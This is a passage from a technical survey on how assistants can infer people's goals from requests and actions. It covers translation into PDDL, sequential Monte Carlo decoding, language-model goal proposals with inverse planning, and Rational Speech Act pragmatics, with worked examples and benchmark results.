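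### Errors that a parser can and can't catch

NIPE's filter catches only syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. In PDDL, the rule that colors must match is written as the condition that some color belongs to both the key and the door. The opposite rule is the same condition with a "not" in front. If the translator leaves out the "not", the code still runs, but the planner calculates an exact posterior for the wrong game. In the yellow key scenario, NIPE would then make the same mistake as GPT-4.

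*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such errors are. Its benchmark pairs 145,918 descriptions of planning problems with correct PDDL. The problems involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarize, for example by asking for all the balls to be in one room.

Many PDDL files can express the same problem, so comparing text isn't enough to tell whether two files are equivalent. The researchers' program turns each file into a graph of objects and relations, adds any facts that must be true whenever the goal is met, and checks whether the two graphs match. GPT-4o, without examples or further training, produced the following results.

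| Result | Share of translations (%) |
|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 3.9 |
| Parses, but has no solution | 1.7 |
| Has a solution, but describes a different problem | 69.6 |
| Correct | 24.8 |

GPT-4o would have scored 94.4% on a test that checked only whether a planner could solve the translated problem. The best model the researchers trained on the task, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, translated 34.2% of problems correctly.

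These figures probably overstate how often an assistant would misunderstand a request. The models often added object types that the benchmark's versions of the block and ball problems don't use, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake. The models also had to write the entire starting state, and many problems involved more than 40 facts, whereas the blue key goal has three conditions. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The distinction between the two kinds of error still matters, though, because a planner will carry out a well-formed wrong goal without warning.

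The benchmark allows one kind of error that matters to an assistant. If a description asks for a tower of three blocks without naming them, the checker accepts a goal that names any three. This is reasonable for grading translations, but a robot given that goal would take apart another tower to get the named blocks, even if three others were within reach.

### What a single translation discards

Even a correct translation can hide another that was almost as likely. In the room with the red key and the red cup, the pragmatic listener heard "red" and assigned probabilities of 0.60 to the key and 0.40 to the cup. One step to the left then raised the cup's probability to 0.83. Suppose a translator is equally uncertain but returns only its most likely goal, the key. The inference program then starts with a probability of 1 for the key, and no number of steps to the left can change that. The robot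 also has no reason to ask a question, because the program gives the cup a probability of 0.

A probabilistic program can represent uncertainty about the world, such as where Alice's key is, but choosing one program discards uncertainty about what the sentence meant. Ying and colleagues set GPT-3.5 to produce varied translations, but ran only one inference per scenario because their pilot tests showed little variation in the results. Their descriptions were clear and followed a few set patterns, whereas everyday requests are usually less explicit.

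### Keeping several translations

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for many translations and use their frequencies as probabilities. If 60 of 100 translations mention the key and 40 mention the cup, the inference starts from 0.60 and 0.40. This works with closed models, but the frequencies estimate how probable a goal is given the sentence, which already includes a prior, rather than the likelihood of the utterance given the goal.

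For example, suppose "Pass the red one" fits the key and the cup equally well, but the translator has seen nine times as many requests for cups as for keys. It may then choose the cup 90% of the time. If the assistant's prior favors the key by three to one because the person is standing at a locked door, multiplying that prior by the translator's probabilities gives three-to-one odds for the cup. The correct odds are three to one for the key, because the sentence is not evidence for either object.

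The assistant can avoid this by using the translations only as a list of candidates, then scoring the person's words against each one, as CLIPS does, and applying its own prior. The result depends on whether the list is complete. In the earlier gem example, the person asked for the red key. Gem A required only the red key, gem C only the blue key, and gem B both. Suppose the translator proposes {red} and {red, blue} but not {blue}. The earlier likelihoods then give the following posterior.

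| Commands considered | Gem A | Gem B | Gem C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| {red} and {red, blue} | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 |

This seemingly negligible difference means that gem C's probability can never rise again, even if the person walks straight to the blue door. One safeguard would be to add at least one command from each goal's plan, even if the translator doesn't generate it.

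CLIPS scores every command on its list, so it doesn't depend on a translator's proposals, but the rules that keep the list manageable can exclude sensible requests. In the gem puzzles, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues removed commands in which one action depended on another, so "Pick up the blue key and pass it to me" has no exact match, although the command to hand over the blue key is close.

### Building goals piece by piece

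Constrained decoding can search a much larger set of commands without listing them. As the language model writes a goal, a program blocks every token that would break the rules of the formal language. This prevents syntax errors, but it can change the probabilities of different meanings.

Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in ordinary text in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They had a model continue "The Fed says" while blocking words of more than five letters. The model began words such as "mortgage" and "inflation", reached the fifth letter and could not finish them. Each token was acceptable when the model chose it, but the program had no way to detect that the word would soon become too long.

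The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose a person says, "Bring the blue key over here." The model is equally likely to begin the goal with "has", meaning that the person should hold the key, or "near", meaning that the key should be close by. After "has", all its continuations are valid. After "near", it usually adds a distance, which the formal language doesn't allow, so only 10% of its probability goes to valid continuations. Blocking invalid tokens leaves the two meanings at 0.50 each. If we instead let the model write freely and keep only the valid goals, "has" accounts for 0.50 of the original probability and "near" for 0.05, or 0.91 and 0.09 after normalizing.

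The second calculation gives the distribution that Lew and colleagues want:

$$P(x \mid \text{constraints}) \propto p(x)\,\Phi(x)$$

Here x is the complete text of a goal, p(x) is the language model's probability for it, and Φ(x) is the score from the constraints. For a grammar, the score is 1 if the text is valid and 0 if it isn't. Generating complete goals and discarding the invalid ones would eventually give the right distribution, but this is slow when valid goals are rare.

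Sequential Monte Carlo approximates this distribution by building many goals at once. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps:

1. Extend each partial goal by one token that the grammar allows.
2. Multiply its weight by the total probability that the language model gave to allowed tokens at that point. If there is a further check on meaning, adjust the weight for that as well.
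3. Resample the partial goals in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones are copied and weak ones tend to disappear.

In the example, five of ten partial goals might begin with "has" and the other five with "near". After the next token, the "has" goals keep a weight of 1, while the "near" goals drop to 0.1. Resampling then leaves about nine "has" goals and one "near" goal. The less likely meaning usually remains, but with only ten samples it can disappear by chance.

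This corrects the distortion from blocking tokens, but the weights still depend on how the language model writes goals. "Near" lost most of its probability because the model tends to write it in an invalid way, which isn't evidence about what the person wants. An assistant should therefore still score the sentence against the finished goals before combining them with the person's actions.

Loula and colleagues tested the method on Planetarium's block problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, received a description and the starting state and had to write the goal. Some versions also checked meaning by simulating a plan known to reach the correct goal and testing whether the proposed goal was true at the end. Correct goals with higher weights count more toward the accuracies below.

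| Method | Accuracy with 10 samples (%) | Accuracy with 50 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 6.3 | – |
| Invalid tokens blocked | 8.6 | – |
| Blocked, weights corrected at the end | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Blocked, meaning checked at the end | 28.9 | 41.6 |
| Blocked, both at the end | 25.7 | 39.3 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, grammar only | 40.1 | 59.5 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, grammar and meaning | 41.9 | 61.1 |

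The first two rows confirm that syntax was a minor problem, since the model still wrote the wrong goal more than 90% of the time when invalid tokens were blocked. Checking complete goals for meaning helped a lot, and sequential Monte Carlo helped more because it could drop poor candidates early.

Surprisingly, sequential Monte Carlo did almost as well without the check on meaning. This grammar-only version has the same target distribution as the method that corrects the weights at the end, so the two should agree given enough samples. With 50 samples, their accuracies were still 59.5% and 6.9%, respectively, so at least one of them must be a poor approximation. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from approximating the distribution better. The check mattered more for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, where adding it to the grammar-only version raised accuracy from 5.2% to 12.5%.

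An assistant can also use the weights to decide when to be cautious. Loula and colleagues grouped goals with the same meaning, added up the weights in each group, and compared the totals with accuracy. The correlation was 0.79 for sequential Monte Carlo with both constraints and 0.14 for the grammar-only method that corrected weights at the end.

An assistant couldn't use the same check on meaning, because it requires a plan that already reaches the correct goal. It could weight each candidate by how well it explains the person's steps so far, as in inverse planning, but the experiment didn't test this. Even with a complete plan, the check would miss some errors, because it accepts any goal that is true at the end. For "Hand me a blue key", a translation that left out the color would pass as long as the plan ended with the person holding a blue key.

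## Letting a language model propose the candidate goals

A list of translations covers different readings of a sentence but may not include the person's real goal. Someone who asks for a blue key could want a gem, a way out of the building or a spare to give to a friend. If the real goal is missing, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the goals on the list.

Suppose the person in the earlier room, with the cup three steps to the left and the red key three steps to the right, can also step ahead or back. They want the red scissors from the drawer, which is one step left and three steps ahead, so they step left once and then ahead three times. With β = 1 and equal priors on the cup and the key, the first step raises the cup's probability from 0.50 to 0.88. The steps ahead are equally poor ways to reach the cup and the key, so they don't change the posterior. The listener still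 gives the cup a probability of 0.88 when the person opens the drawer.

Nobody can write down every goal a person might have, but a language model can suggest the ones that make sense in a particular situation. *Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of chess champion Garry Kasparov playing against his daughter. GPT-3's answer was that he probably cared more about encouraging her to enjoy chess than about winning, whereas a hand-written list of goals for a chess player might well contain only winning.

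Systems that use a language model in this way usually follow four steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the situation and lists possible goals.
2. Each goal gets a prior probability, either an equal share or an estimate from the language model.
3. A planner or the language model estimates how likely the person's actions and words would be under each goal.
4. A program applies Bayes' rule, and does so again as more evidence arrives.

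*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) applies this approach to conversation. Its method, GOOD, extracts goals from what a user says, prompts a language model to simulate users with different intents, and uses the simulated responses to infer a probability for each goal. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) also has a language model play people with different goals, and tests this on grocery shopping and in a simulated home. Both methods need the language model to talk like real users, which instruction-tuned models often fail to do.

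### Priors and proposals

A language model can provide a prior by estimating how likely each goal is before the person does anything. For example, a person holding a kettle probably wants a cup. The prompt must leave out the actions and words that the likelihood accounts for, or the calculation will count them twice.

A proposal only has to find goals worth considering, so the language model can use all the evidence. If a program samples goals from the model and keeps the repeats, it has to correct for how often the model suggests each one. The importance weight of a sampled goal is

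$$w_i = \frac{P(g_i)\,P(e \mid g_i)}{q(g_i \mid e)}$$

where q(g | e) is the probability that the language model proposes goal g after seeing the evidence e.

Suppose the cup and the key are equally likely beforehand, and the person has stepped left. That step has a probability of 0.71 if they want the cup and 0.10 if they want the key. A language model given this step proposes the cup 90 times out of 100 and the key 10 times. Each cup sample gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.71/0.9, or 0.39, and each key sample gets 0.5 × 0.10/0.1, or 0.50. The totals are about 35.5 and 5, so the cup's posterior is 0.88, the correct value. If the program used the proposal frequencies as a prior instead, the cup would get 0.98, because the step would be counted twice, in the proposals and in the likelihood.

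A program that removes duplicates and gives each remaining goal its own prior doesn't need to divide by q. However, it has to detect that "wants the cup" and "wants something to drink from" may be the same goal. If it misses such duplicates and gives every phrasing an equal prior, a goal that appears in three phrasings gets three times the prior weight it should.

If the language model never proposes the right goal, weighting the candidates cannot recover it. Even sensible proposals can miss it. In the block-stacking game from *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, the program proposes words based on groups of letters that often occur together, and misleading groups lead it toward the wrong words. People make similar mistakes, and the program predicted their guesses better than exact inference over hundreds of words did.

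In *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues (2023) tested language models as sources of both goal priors and goal proposals in an inverse planning system. They treated the language model as a stand-in for what people have learned about which goals are common in a given setting. They found that the models provided more useful priors and proposals than a structural baseline prior.

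### Inverse planning with a language model's goals and likelihoods

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used a language model to generate both the goals and the likelihoods. Their method, LAIP, prompts the model to estimate how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis, then applies Bayes' rule in ordinary code.

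In the test, a person chooses among a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. They start where only the Chinese restaurant is visible, walk until they can see whether the Japanese one is open, then return to eat Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the best explanation is that the person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it was open, the person probably has no strong preference. GPT-4o generated 20 hypotheses, which every method then used with equal priors.

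The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the best-fitting hypothesis when the restaurant was closed, and to three hypotheses about weak or changeable preferences when it was open. ReAct and Reflexion are general methods that have a language model reason or review its work in several rounds.

| Method, all with GPT-4o | Restaurant closed (%) | Restaurant open (%) |
|---|---|---|
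| LAIP | 48.4 | 41.8 |
| Single step-by-step prompt | 11.9 | 28.6 |
| ReAct | 3.7 | 21.7 |
| Reflexion | 0.3 | 10.4 |
| Direct question | 1.2 | 12.6 |

An even split would give 5% to one hypothesis and 15% to three combined, so GPT-4o did worse than that when asked directly. ReAct and Reflexion became more confident that the person preferred Chinese food, which the person ended up eating.

A second experiment tested seven language models on ten paths through the restaurants, using one shared set of hypotheses. With LAIP, every model's posteriors correlated with those of an exact Bayesian calculation. The correlations were all at least 0.55, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.94. Asking the models directly, or with a general request to think step by step, did not produce a significant correlation with the exact calculation for any of them.

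Having the language model calculate the posterior from the likelihoods, instead of using code, made no difference for GPT-4o but significantly worsened the results of two weaker models, Mixtral and Gemma 2. Code therefore helped mainly by doing arithmetic that the weaker models got wrong. GPT-4o still did better when it considered each hypothesis separately.

On MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for objects in an apartment, LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5% of the goal questions correctly. GPT-4 alone scored 34.0%, and people scored 74.0%. More than half of LAIP's improvement over GPT-4 came from one of the four question types, in which the person's beliefs change during the search. LAIP got 80.4% of those right and GPT-4 alone got 2.7%, a score low enough to suggest that GPT-4 was making a consistent mistake. On questions where the person had a false belief, LAIP scored 46.6%, slightly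 above GPT-4's 42.7%. BIP-ALM, an earlier inverse planning system built on a smaller, specially trained model, scored 68.0% on them.

In the most open-ended test, Carol wants to book a restaurant for her coworker Alice. She has seen Alice choose food four times, but on three of these occasions illness or a limited menu kept Alice from having what she likes. LAIP gave a combined probability of 0.37 to Alice preferring Thai or Indian food. When asked directly, the language model gave these preferences only 0.05 and put 0.62 on plain or comfort food. Estimating the likelihood of each choice separately under each possible preference helped because a sick person is likely to order something plain whatever they usually prefer.

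Gelpí and colleagues kept the number of hypotheses fixed. They suggest starting with fewer and revising them as evidence arrives. They also warn that a language model may propose stereotypical goals that the later calculation reinforces.

### Hidden goals in a building task

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted actions in place of numerical likelihoods. In its task, a person and a robot take turns placing nine colored pieces on a small grid. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their side, and the result must match both pictures.

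For each mental picture the person might have, a language model predicts what they would do next. Given a second prompt, the model rates how well these predictions match what the person has done so far. The ratings take the place of likelihoods in Bayes' rule, and the robot uses the resulting beliefs when it plans and talks. Ordinary code checks that each move is physically possible.

The researchers gave the system four candidate pictures, each with a prior of 0.25, so they tested the likelihoods but not the proposals. Five graduate students played with three versions of the robot. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, for its speed and cost.

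| Robot | Average steps | People who finished | Trust score afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Same language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The average trust score before the experiment was 68.6. The 10.2-step figure includes games that four frustrated participants abandoned, so it isn't a normal completion time. The average probability of the true picture rose after each of the two belief updates in a typical game. A difference of 1.2 steps among five people is only weak evidence that goal inference helped. The study also didn't include a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

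### Comparisons with newer models working alone

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar hybrid with reasoning models. Its method, thought-tracing, keeps four written hypotheses about what a person believes and wants. At each step, a language model extends the hypotheses and rates how likely the person's latest action would be under each one, on a six-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The program drops low-rated hypotheses and copies high-rated ones, much like sequential Monte Carlo. The model then uses a summary of the hypotheses to answer questions.

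Kim and colleagues leave out the full importance weights because most commercial interfaces don't provide the necessary probabilities. The language model uses the latest action to extend a hypothesis, and the rating then uses the same action again. As in the example with 90 cup proposals, this double counting can make the inference overconfident.

The results below are for about 98 goal questions from a version of MMToM-QA that replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters.

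| Model | Alone (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) | Thought-tracing (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.8 | – | 37.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9 | 44.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.6 | 28.6 | 21.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 29.6 | 40.8 |

A dash replaces GPT-4o's score with a step-by-step prompt because the published figure contradicts the average reported beside it. Thought-tracing alone lowered all four scores. Adding a step-by-step prompt offset the drop in three models, but the reasoning model o1 scored up to 60.2% without thought-tracing. Two other reasoning models scored lower, o3-mini at most 44.9% and DeepSeek R1 24.5%.

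The method did better on questions about beliefs than on questions about goals. On a test of where people think objects are, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.5% to 76.0%, above o1's best score of 73.0%. Its errors about goals seem to come largely from the proposals. The language models often proposed as the goal an object that the person had repeatedly come across and left alone, though someone who wanted it would have picked it up. Giving all the hypotheses equal weight lowered overall MMToM-QA accuracy by 2 to 9 points in the three models tested, so the ratings helped somewhat, but they couldn't help when all four hypotheses were bad.

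*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the language model choose the structure of the Bayesian model too. It starts with the latest action and the few mental states that seem necessary, such as a goal or a belief. The language model proposes values for each and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and AutoToM discards unlikely values. If the posterior is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state or an earlier action, and it applies a small penalty for complexity.

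Across five benchmarks, AutoToM with GPT-4o averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 65.8% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. On BigToM, a set of short stories, it beat Gemini 2.0 Pro by only 0.6 points. On MMToM-QA, it scored 75.5%, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4o alone. A secondary summary of the later conference version of *AutoToM* reports averages of 82.4% for AutoToM and 73.9% for o3-mini. If those figures are right, o3-mini, a reasoning model, trailed AutoToM by less than half as much as GPT-4o alone did.

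The advantage therefore seems to shrink with better models, though not evenly across tasks. GPT-4o didn't need code to apply Bayes' rule in the restaurant task, and o1 beat every version of thought-tracing on goal questions. But DeepSeek R1 did worse on those questions than any of the four models did with thought-tracing and a step-by-step prompt. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, alone or inside a hybrid. A fair test would use the same current reasoning model both ways, with the same evidence and a similar amount of computation.

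Most of the scores also provide little evidence about whether a language model would leave the right goal out of its proposals. In one BigToM question, the model chooses whether a florist believes her roses are fresh or damaged, and one of those answers has to be right. An assistant in a kitchen isn't given a list of possible goals that is sure to include the right one.

### Noticing that a goal is missing

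The posterior can be confident even when the true goal is missing from the candidates. AutoToM stops expanding its model once the posterior is certain enough, and a rule like this could accept the cup as the goal with probability 0.88 while the person walks to the drawer. LAIP's open-ended version has a related weakness. It compares the person's action with six predicted actions and rescales the similarities to sum to one, so an action unlike all six is still treated as a mixture of them.

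The simplest safeguard is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", with a small prior and a likelihood that doesn't favor any particular goal. In the scissors example, suppose this hypothesis has a prior of 0.05 and gives each of the four directions a probability of 0.25, while the cup and the key each have a prior of 0.475.

| Steps so far | Cup | Key | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
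| Left | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Left, ahead | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Left, ahead twice | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Left, ahead three times | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The robot can't fetch "something else", but it can stop reaching for the cup and ask a question.

A low total likelihood can give the same warning. The total likelihood is the denominator of Bayes' rule, and it measures how well the whole list predicted the evidence. With only the cup and the key on the list, it is about 0.00014 for the four steps. Any long series of steps has a low probability, so this number needs a baseline for comparison. A person moving at random would take these steps with probability 0.0039, which is 28 times as high, so the list explains them badly.

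Words need a similar comparison. The part of a sentence's score that doesn't depend on the goal cancels out of the posterior but stays in the total. An oddly phrased request for the cup could therefore have a low total and look like a request for something unlisted. Dividing the total by the sentence's probability under a prompt that mentions no goal removes much of this effect.

People who plan badly can also cause a false alarm. CLIPS allows for bad planning by averaging over many values of β, but this could hide the fact that a goal is missing from the list, because a person heading for the drawer looks like someone who wants the cup and keeps taking wrong turns. A sudden fall in the estimated β is therefore another reason to check the list.

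Once the evidence is surprising, the system can ask the language model for more goals. Suppose the model proposes the scissors, which get half of the catch-all's original prior, or 0.025. The program has to score the new goal on all four steps, including those taken before the goal was added. The four steps have a combined probability of 0.16 if the person wants the scissors, so the posterior for the scissors rises to 0.95.

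A new goal's prior should reflect how plausible the goal was before the person moved, because a language model that has seen the path can always invent a goal that fits it, such as wanting to stand where the person is standing. But if the prior is too close to zero, even a direct correction from the user may not make the goal probable. The prompt for new proposals should also include the goals that have already failed, since the model may otherwise repeat them. Thought-tracing tries to restore variety by paraphrasing its hypotheses when they become too similar, but paraphrasing a wrong goal does not correct it.

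## Counting pragmatic reasoning twice

Given a sentence and a list of goals, a language model can estimate directly how likely each goal is. Some researchers use this estimate as the literal listener in the RSA model, so they don't have to write a lexicon. But the estimate may already include pragmatic reasoning, which the rest of the RSA calculation would then repeat.

In the RSA model, everything the pragmatic listener infers beyond the literal content comes from reasoning about the speaker's choice of words, so the literal listener that the model starts from has to leave those inferences out.

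Language models, however, learn from text by people who chose their words for a reader. People who wanted a red cup, in a room that also had a red key, would mostly have said "cup". A model that learns from enough text of this kind can pick up that "red" probably means the key, without separately learning which objects are red. Children also hear words only as people use them. Smith, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, argue that learners recover literal meanings by making pragmatic inferences about how people use words. But a language model doesn't have to separate literal meanings from pragmatic inferences to predict the next word.

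If a model's interpretation already includes the pragmatic inference, using it as the literal listener adds a second round.

### The red key with a second round

In the earlier room, the literal listener heard "red" and gave the red key a probability of 0.50, and one round of RSA with α = 4 raised this to 0.89. Suppose a language model has learned from speakers like these and already gives the key a probability of 0.89. A researcher who treats this as the literal listener's probability then computes a new speaker from it. For a person who wants the cup, "red" now has a weight of 0.105⁴, or about 0.0001, while "cup" has a weight of 1. A person who wants the red key still says "red" half the time. The new listener therefore gives the key a probability of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.0001), or about 0.9998.

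The odds for the key were 8.5 to 1 and are now about 4,100 to 1, although the person has said only one word. Suppose the person then walks to the cup, three steps to the left, and β = 1. With one round of RSA, the listener favors the cup by the second step, but with two rounds it still favors the key by 10 to 1 when the person reaches the cup.

An extra round of pragmatic reasoning can be correct if the speaker expects a pragmatic listener and so relies on hints. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) cites evidence that people can understand such speakers and adjust to how sophisticated their partner seems. The extra round is a mistake when the listener assumes more reasoning than the speaker did.

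A second round can also make the listener *less* certain, depending on the value of α in that round.

| α in the second round | Probability of the red key |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 1.23 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.9998 |

With α = 1, the calculation assumes a careless speaker who says "red" almost 10% of the time when they want the cup. The people in this example say it only 6% of the time, so the second round weakens a correct inference. The two main experiments that used a language model as the literal listener set α to 1, so they could not show the extreme overconfidence in the last row.

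### Counting the prior twice

A language model's interpretation already includes a prior, as do the translation frequencies discussed earlier, and the RSA calculation can count that prior again. Suppose the person is holding a kettle, which makes the cup three times as likely as the key, and says "the red one", which fits both objects equally well. A language model that reads a description of the whole scene may correctly give the cup a probability of 0.75. If the program then multiplies this answer by the prior, the cup gets 0.90.

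The program can avoid this by asking the language model the same question without the sentence and dividing:

$$P(u \mid g) \propto \frac{P_{\text{LM}}(g \mid u)}{P_{\text{LM}}(g)}$$

In this example, the division gives 1 for both the cup (0.75/0.75) and the key (0.25/0.25), so the sentence correctly counts as no evidence for either. The program can then apply its own prior once. This works only if the model's two answers are consistent.

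### The Wavelength study

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested language models as literal listeners on a wide range of concepts. It used the party game Wavelength, in which a speaker sees a target from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites and gives a short clue, which the listener uses to guess the target. For example, on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one target was 70 and the clue was "early winter". People guessed 76 on average.

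The researchers recruited 708 participants and made 100 items from 50 pairs of concepts, with two targets per pair. Five participants and the researchers each wrote a clue for every item. Fifteen other people guessed from each clue, and the researchers kept the clue whose guesses came closest to the target. They then collected more guesses to reach 40 per item.

They tested 13 language models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model guessed either directly or after reasoning step by step. In the RSA versions, the model's distribution over the scale served as the literal listener. The model also wrote one alternative clue for each possible target. With equal priors, no costs and α = 1, the pragmatic listener simplifies to

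$$L_1(g \mid u) \propto \frac{L_0(g \mid u)}{\sum_{u'} L_0(g \mid u')}$$

The denominator is large when the available clues point strongly to g, so the calculation lowers the probability of targets for which the speaker had other good clues.

The largest model in each family guessed almost as accurately as people, and the best models' average guesses generally correlated with people's at more than 0.9. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy, but RSA did not improve it significantly. RSA made the spread of the models' guesses more like that of people's guesses, but only when the models guessed without reasoning first.

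RSA helped much more with speaking. A language model proposed 32 clues, and the program favored those that the model was likely to write and that were likely to lead a listener to the target. The table shows the average distance between the guesses and the target for clues from Qwen3 32B and from people.

| Source of the clue | Human listeners | Llama 3.3 70B as listener | Qwen3 32B as listener |
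|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15.5 | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Direct answer with RSA | 11.9 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 14.2 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with RSA | 11.6 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| People | 9.0 | 8.5 | 9.9 |

In one item, the scale ran from short to long and the target was 60. Qwen's direct clue was "jeans", and people guessed 84. With RSA, its clue was "novella", and they guessed 49. The human clue, "Hollywood movie", led to an average guess of 59.

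The RSA clues worked better than the human clues when Qwen was the one guessing. They did not when people guessed, probably because Qwen had chosen clues that suited its own interpretations. The human clues also had an advantage, since each was the best of six.

The direct clues suggest that any pragmatics language models learn from human text helps them more with interpreting language than with writing informative clues unaided. A speaker also has more to gain from RSA than a listener does, because the speaker can replace a poor draft with a better one, as in Andreas and Klein's caption game.

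### Why RSA didn't help the listener

The Wavelength researchers offer two explanations. One is that the models' distributions were too narrow for RSA to change much. If a model gives one target a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, and considering the alternatives divides the first target's odds by three, that target's probability falls only to 0.94. If the model had started at 0.50 for each, the same factor would have lowered the first target to 0.25. The models' distributions were narrower than people's, and instruction tuning may be part of the reason.

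The other explanation is that the models had already made the pragmatic inference. When Qwen3 32B reasoned step by step, it often considered what else the speaker could have said. The researchers couldn't check this for direct answers, which come without visible reasoning.

They found little support for a third possibility, that the models wrote poor alternatives. Qwen3 32B had an average error of 11.0 with its own alternatives and 11.3 with those of the much weaker 4B model. The 4B model's error fell only from 17.5 to 17.0 when it used the 32B model's alternatives.

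These results don't show which of the two explanations is right, because both predict that RSA will change little, whichever alternatives it uses. Learning pragmatics can also make a distribution narrower. In the red key example, a listener that has made the inference assigns a probability of 0.89 rather than 0.50. *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (2016) describes how this happens over time. Early in its game, a computer confuses "remove cyan" with "remove red", and a pragmatic listener corrects the mistake. As the computer sees more examples, its literal listener's distribution narrows until the two listeners agree.

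The study also lacks a literal baseline. Scontras and colleagues measure how much pragmatics contributes to an interpretation by subtracting the probability that literal meaning alone would give with the same prior. In the red key example, that is 0.89 minus 0.50. This subtraction isn't possible in the Wavelength study, because it used the language model's answer as the literal meaning. The best models also had little room to improve, since they were already close to human accuracy.

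An experiment could distinguish the explanations by changing which words the speaker may use. If "cup" isn't allowed, a person who wants the cup has to say "red", so a pragmatic listener should switch from favoring the key with probability 0.89 to favoring the cup with probability 0.67. A listener that is merely overconfident about "red" should not switch.

### When models are too literal

The argument about double counting assumes that language models have learned the pragmatics of human text, but two studies of figurative language found that some models interpret sentences too literally.

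In *(RSA)²*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) studied irony. In one example, a student has done poorly on an entrance exam, and her teacher says, "This one is really sharp." Mistral 7B, a small instruction-tuned model, gave a probability of 0.99 to the interpretation that the student is smart and 0.002 to the intended one, that she isn't very clever.

The standard RSA model can't interpret irony at all. If the literal listener gives a meaning zero probability, the speaker never uses those words for it, and the pragmatic listener gives it zero too. The researchers therefore added a variable r for the speaker's rhetorical strategy, which here is either literal or ironic. The listener interprets the sentence under each strategy and averages the results:

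$$L_1(g \mid u) = \sum_r L_1(g \mid u, r)\,P(r \mid u)$$

A language model estimates both the meaning under each strategy and the probability of each strategy. The table shows the average probability of the intended meaning in 50 test scenarios, half of them ironic.

| Version | Language model's interpretation | After a round of RSA |
|---|---|---|
| No strategies | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Average over strategies | 0.74 | 0.80 |
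| Most likely strategy only | 0.85 | 0.84 |

In the ironic scenarios, the version without strategies gave the intended meaning a probability of only 0.48 before the RSA round, while all the versions with strategies gave it more than 0.8. But in the sincere scenarios, the model gave the literal strategy an average probability of only 0.55, which lowered the probability of the intended meaning from 0.95 to 0.77 in the version with the best overall score. Most of the improvement in that version came from asking the model to consider irony, since the RSA round added nothing.

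*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) tested how three language models interpret statements about the price of a kettle, a watch or a laptop. If someone says that a kettle cost $10,000, people assume the speaker is exaggerating. People also tend to read "$50" as approximate and "$48" as exact. When asked how likely various prices were after such statements, the models mostly underestimated exaggeration, and they favored exact readings for round numbers, the opposite of the human pattern.

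The models' estimates of typical prices correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, and their estimates of whether a buyer would find a price expensive correlated at 0.78 to 0.97. The researchers put these estimates into an RSA model in which the speaker may want to convey the price, their annoyance at it, or both. A speaker who only wants to express annoyance can say that a kettle cost "$10,000", because a literal listener would conclude that they are annoyed. The pragmatic listener also takes into account that kettles almost never cost that much, so it infers that the buyer is annoyed and paid less.

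The table shows how well each method's interpretations correlated with people's.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Prompt with an example of RSA reasoning | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Prompt with an example about typical prices | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
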